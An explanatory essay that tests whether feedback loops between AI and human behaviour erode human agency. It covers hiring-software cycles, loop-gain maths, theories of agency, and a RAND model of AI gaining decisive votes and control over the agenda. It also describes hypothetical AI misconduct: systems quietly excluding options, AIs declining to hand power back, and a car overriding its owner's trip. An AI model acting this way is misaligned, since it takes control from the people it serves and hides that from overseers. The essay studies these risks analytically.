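# Optimisation loops between AI and human behaviour, and whether they threaten human agency

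## The claim and the argument behind it

In an optimisation loop between AI and human behaviour, companies adjust an AI system to what people do, people adjust to the system, and their changed behaviour guides the next adjustment. Some writers on AI and society claim that such loops now occur in much of ordinary life, that each advance in AI intensifies them, and that people inside them become steadily less able to choose otherwise. The claim draws on AI safety research and an older philosophy of technology, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts of it than for others.

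Hiring shows how such a loop can start. An applicant gives a CV and a job posting to a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to write and rewrite it) and asks for a version that fits the posting. The employer has more applications than anyone can read, so it uses software to score how closely each CV matches the same posting. Applicants notice that close matches get through, so they tailor their CVs more heavily and apply more widely. The employer then receives more CVs that look more alike, and relies more on the software. Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring-software company Greenhouse, calls this an "AI doom loop" in an interview with Royle (2026), *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad*. He argues that each side uses AI to solve its own problem and makes the market worse for both.

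In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) simulated the applicants' half of this cycle. The experiment used real CVs and job postings from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 and had three language models rewrite each CV ten times. Similarity between CV and posting stood in for automated screening. After a single rewrite, more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20 had lost their places, and the CVs had grown more alike. Between 37 and 74 percent of the rewritten sentences had no support in the original CV. Removing or replacing those sentences undid nearly all of the gain in similarity to the posting, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places.

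That simulation covers only one direction of adjustment, because its scoring method did not change in response to the applicants. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used language models both to write CVs and to screen them. They found that models tend to rate CVs they wrote above human-written ones of equal quality. In their simulated hiring pipelines for 24 occupations, an applicant who used the same model as the employer was 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than an equally qualified applicant with a human-written CV. They suggest that if this advantage lasted over many hiring rounds, the style of the dominant models could become entrenched, but they did not simulate later rounds. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, are now old. Simple fixes, such as instructing the model to ignore where a CV came from, cut the bias by 17 to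 63 percent.

It is less clear how closely real hiring resembles this. Hirevue, which also sells hiring software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, reports that 71 percent of candidates use AI for their CVs while 43 percent of HR teams use it to screen them, according to an interview in Tom's Guide's *AI can find the words, not the experience*. On those figures, the loop is well established among applicants but only partial among employers.

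Optimising means adjusting choices or settings to make some quantity, the target, as high or as low as possible. The claim about AI and human behaviour has two readings, depending on who is optimising.

In one reading, AI systems optimise people's behaviour. The standard example is a recommender, the software that picks what each user of a video or social media platform sees next. Engineers train it to raise viewing time, and one way to do that is to change what people want to watch. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, adds that what people see affects culture and politics, which in turn affect the rules governments make for AI.

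In the other reading, people themselves optimise for measurable targets, using AI as a tool. The applicant has set out to maximise the match score, which can happen without a machine steering anyone. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for an advanced stage of this, in which a simplified and usually numerical version of a person's values replaces the richer original.

The readings call for different remedies. If a recommender is steering its users, engineers can train it towards something other than viewing time. Changing the target would do little for an applicant who will chase whatever score employers use. An employer who replaced the similarity score with a skills test would soon see applicants using AI to prepare for it, which might be an improvement if the preparation taught them the skill. Hiring mostly illustrates people optimising themselves. Employers wanted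 fewer applications to read, and the change in how people describe their working lives was a by-product.

### Six premises

The full argument, from mutual adjustment to a danger for human agency, needs six premises:

1. AI systems and human behaviour adjust to each other.
2. The adjustment reinforces itself: each advance in AI draws people further into optimisation, and their behaviour feeds the next advance.
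3. Counteracting forces, such as backlash, regulation and loss of interest, are too weak to stop it.
4. The result is a loss of meaningful agency, and not merely a different way of living.
5. The process differs from the ordinary adoption of a new technology.
6. It is a systemic risk of its own.

Premises 1 to 3 are causal claims that data could in principle settle. The hiring case gives decent support to the mutual adjustment in premise 1. Premise 2 requires that, beyond both sides using AI, the employers' response pushes applicants further in the same direction and all this activity helps bring about the next advance in AI. Job seekers who pay about $20 for a tool that applies to jobs for them do help fund its next version, but that is weak evidence for a claim about the direction of AI as a whole.

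Assessing premise 4 requires a standard of value as well as facts. Human agency is, roughly, people's capacity, individually or together, to form their own aims, choose among real options and affect what happens. An applicant who must use AI to have any chance of an interview has lost the realistic option of applying without it, while another who always hated writing cover letters has gained free time. Counting applications cannot settle whether the loss outweighs the gain.

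The last two premises are about classification, and both face obvious challenges. Applicants were already loading their CVs with keywords for older screening software. Mike Hudy, Hirevue's chief science officer, told Tom's Guide that using AI to state true experience more clearly is not fundamentally different from asking a career coach to look over a CV. His comparison challenges premise 5, at least for honest users. The challenge to premise 6 is that the optimisation loop may be one part of gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them.

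Refuting any one premise blocks the full conclusion, but what survives depends on which premise fails. If the counteracting forces are strong enough, the process slows and settles, and the remaining question is how bad things are when it does. If premise 5 or 6 fails, the loss of agency could be just as serious, but it would be an old problem, or part of one that researchers already study under another name.

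### Feedback, loop gain and systemic risk

Premises 2 and 3 refer to feedback, which has a more exact meaning here than in everyday use. Feedback is self-reinforcing when a change causes more change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl. It is counteracting when a change causes a response that reduces it, as when a room warms up and the thermostat turns the heating off.

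Hiring contains both kinds of loop. On the reinforcing side, Hindustan Times' *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters* cites Greenhouse data in which the average candidate sends 239 percent more applications than before ChatGPT, and a LinkedIn finding that two-thirds of recruiters plan to use more AI for screening calls. Companies have also begun to push back. OpenAI accepts at most five applications from one person in six months, and Anthropic asks candidates not to send cover letters written entirely by AI. Greenhouse now lets job seekers mark one vacancy a month as their "dream job", and Chait told Royle that employers hire those candidates at roughly five times the rate of other applicants. However, he is describing his own product, and people who choose one job carefully may be stronger candidates to begin with.

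Whether such a process settles or runs away depends on its loop gain, written g: how much further change one unit of change causes on each pass through the loop. Take some invented numbers. A new tool leads job seekers in a city to send 1,000 extra applications. Employers tighten their filters in response, and the people whom the filters now turn away send 500 more to make up for it. Each application has caused half an application on the next pass, so g is 0.5. The pass after that brings 250, then 125, and so on. Measured in units of the first change, the total is

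1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), for g from 0 up to but not including 1.

To derive the formula, let T be the total as a multiple of the first change. Everything after the first change is the same series scaled down by g, so T = 1 + gT, which gives T = 1/(1 − g). With g = 0.5 the total is twice the first change, or 2,000 applications. With g = 0.9 it is ten times the first change, and with g = 0.99 a hundred times. At g = 1 each pass adds as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit, and above 1 each pass adds more than the one before.

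So a self-reinforcing loop need not run away. If its gain is below 1, it amplifies the first change and then levels off. Showing that a loop reinforces itself (premise 2) therefore does not show that it will keep going, and the argument needs premise 3 for that. In the simplest case, counteracting forces subtract from the gain. If the reinforcing part alone has a gain of 1.2, and application caps and fatigue take off 0.4, the net gain is 0.8 and the total change levels off at five times the first change. A runaway requires the net gain to stay at 1 or more after all such subtractions.

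It is hard to tell the two situations apart from early data. Three passes after the first change, a loop with a gain of 0.9 has produced about 3.4 times that change and will level off at ten times, while a loop with a gain of 1.1 has produced about 4.6 times and will keep growing. A steep rise in applications could also come from outside the loop, because applying now takes almost no effort or because jobs have become scarce. Each new AI model also gives the loop another push. Ten pushes of one unit each through a loop with a gain of 0.5 add up to twenty units of change, which would look like endless growth but would stop once new models stopped coming. The Greenhouse figures are compatible with all of these explanations.

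The formula also assumes that the gain stays constant, which it rarely does in practice. A CV can only match a posting so closely, and a person has only so many hours to give to any loop, so even a gain above 1 must eventually fall. But the loop might level off only once nobody can find work without the tools. A loop with a gain below 1 can also do harm, because it can still amplify a small bad change tenfold.

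Systemic risk (premise 6) arises from how the parts of a system interact and can damage the whole, even when each part works as intended. CeSIA's example is the 2008 financial crisis, which came from the combined decisions of many institutions and not from any single bank. Hiring has the same structure on a small scale. Even when each applicant behaves sensibly, the software computes similarity correctly and the employer saves time, the shortlist can become a worse guide to who would do the job well. CeSIA also describes pressure to adopt AI as self-reinforcing, because firms that do not automate risk becoming uncompetitive, people who do without AI assistance may fall behind, and each shift makes it harder to reverse course. The chapter does not estimate how strong this pressure is, so it supports the existence of a loop but does not establish its gain.

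The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy as its two systemic risks. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the concerns about autonomy include how using AI may change the way people practise and maintain their skills. But a person can lose a skill through disuse without any loop. The report's category supports the idea that autonomy is at stake on a systemic scale, while premise 6 is the further claim that the loop deserves its own entry.

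### From Ellul's technique to Ivliev's engine

The idea of a technical process that feeds on itself is much older than modern AI. The French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul published *La Technique ou l'Enjeu du siècle* in 1954, and it appeared in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*. Its subject is what he called technique, "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity (quoted in *Jacques Ellul on Adaptation of Human Beings to the Technical Milieu*, on the blog The Frailest Thing, 2017). Technique includes machines, but also methods for training athletes or running an election campaign, and it would include a method for getting a CV past a filter.

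In a 1963 essay, Ellul described technique as autonomous with respect to values, ideas and the state, and as "self-determining in a closed circle". *Ellul and Technique*, from the International Jacques Ellul Society, lists self-augmentation and a tendency toward acceleration among the features he saw in technical progress. Self-augmentation, in which one technical advance supplies both the means and the need for the next, is close to premise 2. Premise 3 also has a precursor in Ellul's later book *The Technological System*, which includes a section called "The Absence of Feedback", where feedback means a system's capacity to correct its own errors.

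Ellul's position is stronger than the argument about AI requires. Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, attribute to him both technological autonomy and technological determinism, and compare him with later theorists such as Langdon Winner. A closed circle that determines itself without human intervention leaves people no role. An optimisation loop, however, runs through human choices at every pass, and a different choice can lower its gain. Ellul's position also makes premise 5 harder to defend, because if technique was already augmenting itself in 1954, AI may be continuing an old process rather than starting a new kind of process.

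*An Executive Briefing on the Architecture of a Systemic Crisis* (Ivliev, 2025) ties these themes to AI and is useful because it puts most of the argument in one place. It is an informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site, not peer-reviewed research. It has hardly been influential, as a listing of Ivliev's posts shows it with 0 points and 0 comments.

Ivliev argues that human short-term bias is turning into a "self-reinforcing techno-economic engine that erodes human agency". The "myopic lens", μ, is a set of six ways in which institutions misperceive the world, such as favouring the near term and mistaking a metric for the goal behind it. The "optimization engine", θ, is the power that institutions direct according to these misperceptions. It consists of computing power and capital, the range of tasks AI can perform, and AI's capacity to improve itself. Ivliev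 then writes Risk = f(μ, θ) but never defines the function f. The expression is therefore shorthand rather than a model, and nobody could use it to calculate whether the engine stabilises or keeps accelerating.

The evidence in the post has a similar gap. Ivliev cites a June 2025 poll in which 49 percent of American adults accepted at least one widely shared falsehood, and a benchmark on which the difference between American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percent within a year. The poll measures opinion at a single time, and the benchmark result is about a race between developers. Neither tracks how people and AI systems adjust to each other over several rounds, which is what premises 1 and 2 are about. The post still predicts that human oversight will become unattainable "within a single-digit business cycle" and calls for hard caps on the computing power behind the most advanced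 AI.

Ivliev's longer essay *Wetware's Default* is more careful about premise 3. It grants that institutions have sometimes overcome short-termism, citing the Dutch water boards, Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Ivliev argues that these worked because the threat was measurable, the incentives to cooperate were good, and the hazard changed slowly enough for lawmakers to keep up, and that AI fails all three conditions. That may be true of competition between states over the most capable models, but it is doubtful as a claim about every loop between AI and human behaviour. For example, employers could count the flood of applications as it arrived and had their own reasons to reduce it, and some changed their rules within a few years of ChatGPT's release without waiting for lawmakers.

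## What losing human agency would mean

Even if premises 1 to 3 hold and optimisation loops keep drawing people further in, these people might come to live differently without losing meaningful agency. Premise 4 is that they do lose it. Whether this is true depends on what "agency" means. The word has at least four senses, and someone can lose agency in one sense while keeping it in the others.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes an agent by a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all of this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room has several of these to a small degree. If human agency is also a profile, a new technology can raise one part of it and lower another. There may be no single scale that combines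 the parts, so it may make little sense to ask whether people have more or less agency overall.

### Four accounts of agency

One account, which draws on the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, equates agency with having real options. Sen argued that a society should judge how people are doing by what they are actually able to do and be. A person who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. (Sen called such options "capabilities" and used "agency" more narrowly, for the pursuit of goals that a person values.) Brookings' *The agency paradox* stresses that for Sen the point of development is to let people pursue their own goals, whatever those are. On this account, people lose agency when an option they had reason to value disappears or would mean giving up too much, as when a job applicant can no longer get an interview without using AI.

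A person with plenty of options may still act on desires that are not really their own. In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving, so an addict who gives in acts against their own will. Gerald Dworkin used the same distinction in his theory of autonomy, which holds that autonomous people can reflect critically on their first-order desires and either accept them or try to change them. In his early work he added that this reflection must be free of manipulation, because otherwise a skilled manipulator could implant both a desire and the approval of it.

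Agency can also mean competence, the ability to do something without help. Nobody is competent at everything, and most people in rich countries cannot grow their own food, so anyone using this definition has to say which competences matter. One that may matter is the ability to judge whether help is any good. Chai and Railton point out that agents learn by acting and comparing what happens with what they expected. People who let a helper act for them get less of that feedback, and may in time become worse at both doing the task and judging the helper.

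The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that never happens. A slave with a kind master may go years without being ordered to do anything unpleasant, but still depends on the master's goodwill. Only a check on the master's power would make the slave free, and better treatment does not provide one. This is the only one of the four accounts on which people can lose agency while their options, desires and skills all stay the same.

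### Why contentment does not settle the matter

People who are happy living among AI systems may still have lost something important, because people's preferences can adapt to the options they have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster called a preference adaptive when people come to want less because less is within their reach, through a process that they neither choose nor notice. The title refers to a fable in which a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. People with adaptive preferences may be genuinely content, but their contentment is an effect of the missing options, so it cannot show that the options did not matter.

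Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that a slow loss of autonomy is an existential risk to humanity. Slaveholders in the American South claimed that the people they enslaved were happy and so did not need freedom. Krook replies that a captive can never truly be happy, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery: "Slaves sing most when they are most unhappy." Douglass's testimony shows that observers badly misread what they saw. However, the general claim that nobody can be happy without freedom is hard to prove, and Krook's argument does not depend on it. If Elster is right, the happiness could be real and still not justify the conditions that produced it.

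Adaptive preferences are easy to allege, and a critic could use the idea to dismiss every satisfied user of AI. Elster set limits on it. People who deliberately train themselves to want less, for example by learning to enjoy life without a car, are shaping their own character rather than adapting without noticing. And if people could easily have had the alternative and still turn it down, its absence cannot explain their preference. The idea is therefore partly testable. Researchers can make the alternative easily available again and see what people choose, though a habit can outlast the shortage that caused it. Satisfaction scores alone cannot test premise 4, which is one reason to study behaviour directly, as Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) does with 1.5 million chatbot conversations.

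### Four hard cases

Consider four people. A driver cannot find her way without GPS. An executive delegates much of his work to AI but can take it back. A satisfied user of a video platform has tastes that its feed has shaped. A worker dislikes AI but must use it to keep her job. The accounts give quite different verdicts on them:

| | Real options | Authorship of desires | Unaided competence | Freedom from unchecked power |
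|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | More, while GPS works | Intact | Lost | Mostly intact if she can switch services |
| Executive | Intact | Intact | Intact at first | Intact |
| Satisfied user | Mostly intact | In doubt | Intact | Lost if nobody can check the platform |
| Worker | Fewer | Intact | Intact at first | Depends on her power against the employer |

A driver who relies on a navigation device can reach more places but has lost the skill of finding her own way. She still chooses the destination, so it would be odd to say the device runs her life. The lost skill matters mostly as a backup. When the signal fails, she can use only the routes she remembers. If a single company supplied all navigation, it could also steer her past certain shops without her noticing. With several services to choose from, she has lost competence but only a little agency.

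The executive seems to be in the best position, but that depends on what "can take it back" means. He needs both the authority to do so and the ability to tell when he should. Some researchers fear that AI users will become thoughtless "approvers", according to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. After five years of approving whatever the system proposes, the executive may still have the authority but not know when to use it.

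The satisfied user is the most disputed case. The user can still search for other videos, so the options are mostly there. For Frankfurt, the user's approval of these tastes counts strongly in their favour. Dworkin would want to know how that approval came about, and Pettit would object to the platform's power to change the feed at will, however pleasant it is now. Elster's sour grapes fit less well, because the feed did not put other videos out of reach. Its influence is closer to manipulation, or perhaps just to exposure. Krook reports a complaint by Jack Conte, who runs the creator-funding company Patreon, that platforms now ignore which accounts people chose to follow and show them whatever the algorithm predicts will be most engaging. If he is right, the user's options are weaker than they look.

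A sceptic may reply that parents, friends and advertisers shaped people's preferences long before feeds existed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument about nudges, which influence people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any option, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. He argues that every choice has to be presented in some way, so objecting to influence in general is pointless. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that every city has a layout, but many old cities grew without a planner. Likewise, everyone's tastes have causes, but it does not follow that a company is adjusting those causes to raise viewing time.

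This reply shows that the feed differs from a circle of friends, but not that the user is worse off. Dold and Lewis (2024) offer a more useful test, connecting autonomy with the resources and freedoms that let people learn what they prefer and experiment with ways of living. By that standard, a feed supports users' agency when it introduces them to unfamiliar music and leaves them free to drop it, but undermines their agency when it keeps returning them to whatever held their attention last month, even if they enjoy it.

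The worker's case is almost the reverse of the user's. Her desires are entirely her own, which is why she resents the tool, but she cannot refuse to use it without unacceptable consequences. How much this matters depends on whether she could find work with another employer and whether a union can bargain over the terms. A satisfaction survey would pick up her complaint but miss the user's situation. If she later comes to like the tool, she may have found that it is good, or she may have stopped wanting to work without it because she had no way to do so.

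So premise 4 is ambiguous until its defenders say which loss they mean. Of the four accounts, authorship and options come closest to the sense of "human agency" in premise 4. Competence and checks on power make those two secure. Pettit would consider this too weak, since for him unchecked power is itself the loss. But on either view, the driver's lost skill supports premise 4 much less than the worker's lost option does.

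### Krook's dilemma

Krook imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do a wide range of human tasks by itself, that acts in humanity's best interests rather than manipulating people. It also makes better decisions than they do. People then face what he calls a catch-22. They can decide for themselves and get worse outcomes, or submit to the AGI "as something of a slave".

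He rests the argument on four assumptions:

1. Humans have free will and autonomy, and no reward can adequately compensate for losing their autonomy.
2. AI capabilities are growing exponentially, and AI will become smarter than humans at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more decisions as AI gets smarter, until it becomes illogical for them to decide about their own lives.
4. Once machines make important decisions, institutions will come to prefer them and will resist human decision-making.

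Assumptions 1 and 3 conflict. If nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, then refusing the AGI's better decisions to protect one's autonomy is not illogical. Refusing looks illogical only to someone who ignores autonomy when comparing outcomes. Krook could answer that assumption 3 predicts what people will do, and that tired or busy people do ignore autonomy. That is a fair answer, but it means people might resist the temptation to defer to the AGI, so they would not be in a catch-22.

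Krook's own evidence on how far people will give in is mixed. In one study he cites, people preferred legal advice from a chatbot to advice from a lawyer. In another, people were willing to rely on a language model for questions of property, tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not for divorce or civil proceedings. Some users of the companion chatbot Replika consult it on decisions large and small, while others consult it only on low-stakes ones. These people seem to consider how personal a decision is, as well as how good the machine is, when choosing whether to consult it. Dating apps are a counterexample, because choosing a match is personal, yet Tinder has tested a feature that does it for users tired of choosing.

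"Better" is also hard to define when a choice has no right answer. Krook supports assumption 2 partly with exam results, such as the rise from 50 percent for GPT-3 to 90 percent for GPT-4 on the US medical licensing exam, but exam questions have right answers. When a patient must weigh a longer life against a less painful one, an AI can decide better only relative to what the patient cares about. An aligned AGI might identify those priorities accurately. But for some choices, such as whom to marry or how to vote, the outcome is good partly because the person made the choice themselves, so no adviser could produce the same outcome by choosing for them.

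Driving is a good test of whether handing a decision to AI must mean submitting to it. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. A passenger who gives up steering for that added safety still decides where to go. Krook then imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because rain has made the roads hazardous. That car would be deciding for its owner whether the party is worth the risk, rather than carrying out the owner's aim safely.

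Choosing to delegate can therefore be an exercise of agency, and people delegate constantly, to accountants, surgeons and guides. The executive exercises agency because he set the aims, knew the alternatives, can judge the results and can stop. Delegation does not always require the power to stop at any moment. In Gerald Dworkin's favourite example, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore his pleas until they have passed the Sirens. He gives up control for an hour to get what he wants on reflection. Giving up control permanently is different. John Stuart Mill argued that the principle of freedom cannot justify selling oneself into slavery, because the sale gives up all future use of the freedom that was supposed to justify it.

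The dilemma is therefore only as strong as assumption 4, which would turn revocable delegation into permanent submission. Krook supports it by analogy with a conservatorship, in which a judge transfers a person's power over their own money and life choices to a guardian. The analogy fits outsourcing poorly, because the person under a conservatorship does not choose it. It fits much better if insurers, employers and courts start to penalise people who decide for themselves. In one respect Krook's future would be worse than a conservatorship, because a judge can end a conservatorship but nobody would have authority over the imagined AGI.

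Koralus describes a different dilemma, in which refusing AI does not protect agency either. He defines agency as the ability to choose effective means to one's ends, and autonomy as having priorities that come from oneself. People who do without AI may lose agency because modern life has become too complex to manage, particularly if their competitors use it. People who rely on it may slip into "autocomplete for life" and lose autonomy. This dilemma is closer to the situation of job applicants than Krook's all-wise machine is. It can also be avoided, because the threat to autonomy comes from systems that steer users. Koralus proposes AI systems that ask questions and support open-ended inquiry, as Socrates did, so that the user still makes the judgement. It is unclear whether people would choose a demanding assistant over one that simply gives the answer.

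### Collective agency and the RAND model

A group can lose control of its affairs while its members' private lives stay much the same. The residents of a town might choose their own jobs, friends and films while software in effect decides the town's budget. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make this kind of loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

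A decisive coalition is a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

When five people decide by majority vote, any three of them can carry a decision. There are ten ways to pick three people out of five, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If one AI with two votes replaces two of the people, the number falls to four. The AI can win with any one of the three remaining people, and those three can win together without it. If the AI replaces a third person and takes that vote too, it can win alone.

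| | Five people | Three people, AI with two votes | Two people, AI with three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal coalitions | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Members in each | 3 | 2 in three of them, 3 in the other | 1 |
| Minimal coalitions with the AI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance that a given person's vote decides | 37.5% | 25% | 0% |
| Chance that the AI's vote decides | – | 75% | 100% |

The last two rows assume that every other member votes yes or no by coin toss. With five people, one person's vote decides the result only if the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of 16 cases. When the AI has two votes and three people have one each, a person decides the result only if the other two people both vote against the AI, which happens in 2 of 8 cases. The AI decides the result unless all three people agree, which means it decides in 6 of 8 cases. The AI is therefore three times as likely as any one person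 to decide the result, although it has only twice as many votes.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three mechanisms that erode human agency. Two of them are human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. The example combines these two, but the first can also happen alone. If two people leave the group and no AI joins, three people remain, any two of whom can win. The number of minimal coalitions drops from ten to three, and their size from three to two. Only the third metric, composition, can therefore be used to distinguish the arrival of AI from an ordinary reorganisation.

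The remaining mechanism is AI agenda control, in which an AI shapes the options that people get to choose from. Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded. Suppose the five people keep all their votes, and an AI without a vote draws up the shortlist. Someone who looked only at the voting would still find ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. But a proposal can pass only if the AI lists it and three people vote for it, so over the whole process each of the ten minimal coalitions consists of the AI and three people. The metrics can capture agenda control only if whoever applies them includes the step of choosing the options.

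The model defines what an erosion of agency would look like but does not show that one is under way. Showing that would require counting coalitions in real institutions over several years. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations and governments do this, since no single change may look alarming. They also recommend testing how new AI systems affect human decision-making and checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. Boudreaux says that he and his colleagues are now developing "agency audits" for this purpose. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI has authority over. A low override rate could mean that the AI's recommendations are excellent or that people have stopped paying attention.

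They also recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a rule would depend on its wording. In the example with three people and a two-vote AI, every decisive coalition already contains at least one human, so a rule that required only human presence would change nothing. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly questions whether human review of the output is enough to preserve accountability. A stricter rule could require humans to hold a majority of the votes in every decisive coalition. A coalition of one person and the AI would not meet this requirement, because the AI holds two of the three votes.

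It also isn't always clear what counts as an AI member. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, from AI Frontiers, suggests that AI could help people vote on far more ballot questions than they have time to study, perhaps hundreds at once. If each proxy votes as its owner would on reflection, the coalitions are still human and people control more of what their government does. But suppose two of the five voters use proxies built on the same model, and the model leans the same way for both when they have given no guidance. On those questions, the two proxies vote alike, and the group again consists of three people and an AI with two votes.

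Social choice theory can also help to keep people in charge. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that takes in people's preferences and returns a collective decision, and evaluates that rule by the theory's established criteria. An AI that faithfully computed the majority view of five people would announce every decision but have no vote, so all ten minimal coalitions (any three of the five people) would remain human. Collective agency depends on whose preferences determine the result, even if someone or something else produces it.

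A group may keep all its votes and still lose a kind of agency that measures based on coalitions miss. *Collective Agency Freedom as the Engine of a Common Good Dynamic* proposes three dimensions of collective agency, which are the freedom to imagine things together, to organise around shared goals, and to achieve them. The RAND metrics mostly concern the power to achieve goals. If everyone in a town consulted the same chatbot before a public meeting and arrived with the same three ideas, they would still cast every vote themselves, but they would not have imagined the options entirely by themselves.

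### Could the end state be a human dictator?

Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of agency erosion as "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". In the example, the AI reaches it with three of the five votes. A person with three votes would reach it too, and a founder with 60 percent of a company's voting shares already meets this definition for any decision that needs a simple majority. The definition even fits a group of five people who each have a veto, because the only minimal coalition is all five of them. That group may be slow to decide, but nobody in it is powerless. The definition therefore has to be read together with the composition metric.

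For everyone outside the single coalition, it may hardly matter whether the dictator is human. They have no say either way, and on Pettit's account they are equally unfree. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) counts it as collective disempowerment whether power concentrates in a small group of people or leaves humans entirely. It gives two reasons to worry more about AI: there may be little democratic oversight of it, and its actions may be harder to understand than a human's. But it compares AI with an American president, whom voters can remove, rather than with a dictator, who faces no such check and can be as secretive as an AI.

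The better reason to separate the two cases is how long they might last. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never recover from the end state: the AIs would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and AI systems embedded in many institutions would be hard to remove. A human dictator may be just as unwilling to hand power back, but dictators die, and while they live they depend on soldiers, officials and engineers, who keep their skills and can refuse to cooperate. A dictator whose AI systems did that work would be much harder to remove. In such a state, the composition metric would be misleading if it recorded that AI systems took the decisions but not who controlled those systems.

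## How AI systems change the behaviour they learn from

Recommenders are the easiest systems on which to test premises 1 and 2 for preferences and habits, because platforms train them on their own users' choices. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) describe the cycle in *Human-AI coevolution*. A video platform records what each user watches and skips. Engineers train a recommender on these records to predict what the user will choose next. The recommender puts those videos at the top of the screen, and the user mostly picks from them. The platform records these picks too, and engineers use them in the next round of training as evidence of the user's taste, even though the recommender helped to produce them.

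Pedreschi and colleagues argue that, compared with older influences such as librarians and television advertisements, recommenders are more pervasive and persuasive, work faster, leave a fuller record and create more complex interactions. Their speed and fuller record matter most for the cycle. A librarian may never learn whether a reader finished a book, but a platform records immediately whether a user finished a video and can retrain its recommender with little human oversight.

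A loop can also reinforce itself in the data without any change in the people it records. Ensign and colleagues, whose work Pedreschi and colleagues review, simulated software that sends police officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime rate. Officers discover more crime where they patrol, and their reports go back into the software, which then sends them to the same districts again. The recorded pattern of crime ended up far from the historical one, although nobody in the simulation had become more criminal. Similarly, a user's record may fill up with football because the platform offered little else, even if the user's preferences have not shifted.

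Only a few studies follow the whole cycle. Datasets usually show what users chose but not what the recommender had offered them, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. Some researchers have turned to theory instead. Jiang and colleagues modelled a perfectly accurate recommender and found that users' interests quickly degenerated. Some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed this.

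### When retraining settles

A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They study what happens when a company responds to such changes in the usual way, by retraining its model on the latest data.

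Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce while the company uses that model. The loss, ℓ, measures how far a prediction is from what happened. Retraining then follows this rule:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), for data Z drawn from D(θₜ)

In words, each new model is the best fit to the behaviour that the previous model brought about. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles at a single stable model if

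ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of people's behaviour, the most that the data can shift when the settings change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the settings change, and β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change by one unit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero when that ratio is below 1. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

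One of their proofs contains an example that can serve as a very simple recommender. Suppose the model predicts that a user will watch θ hours of chess videos in a week, and she then watches 1 + εθ hours on average. She would watch one hour if the model predicted none, and each predicted hour adds ε hours because the platform shows her more chess. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles if ε is between 0 and 1. (In this example, ε is also the loop gain.) If the first model predicts zero, retraining produces these predictions:

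| Round of retraining | Prediction with ε = 0.5 | Prediction with ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 4.64 |
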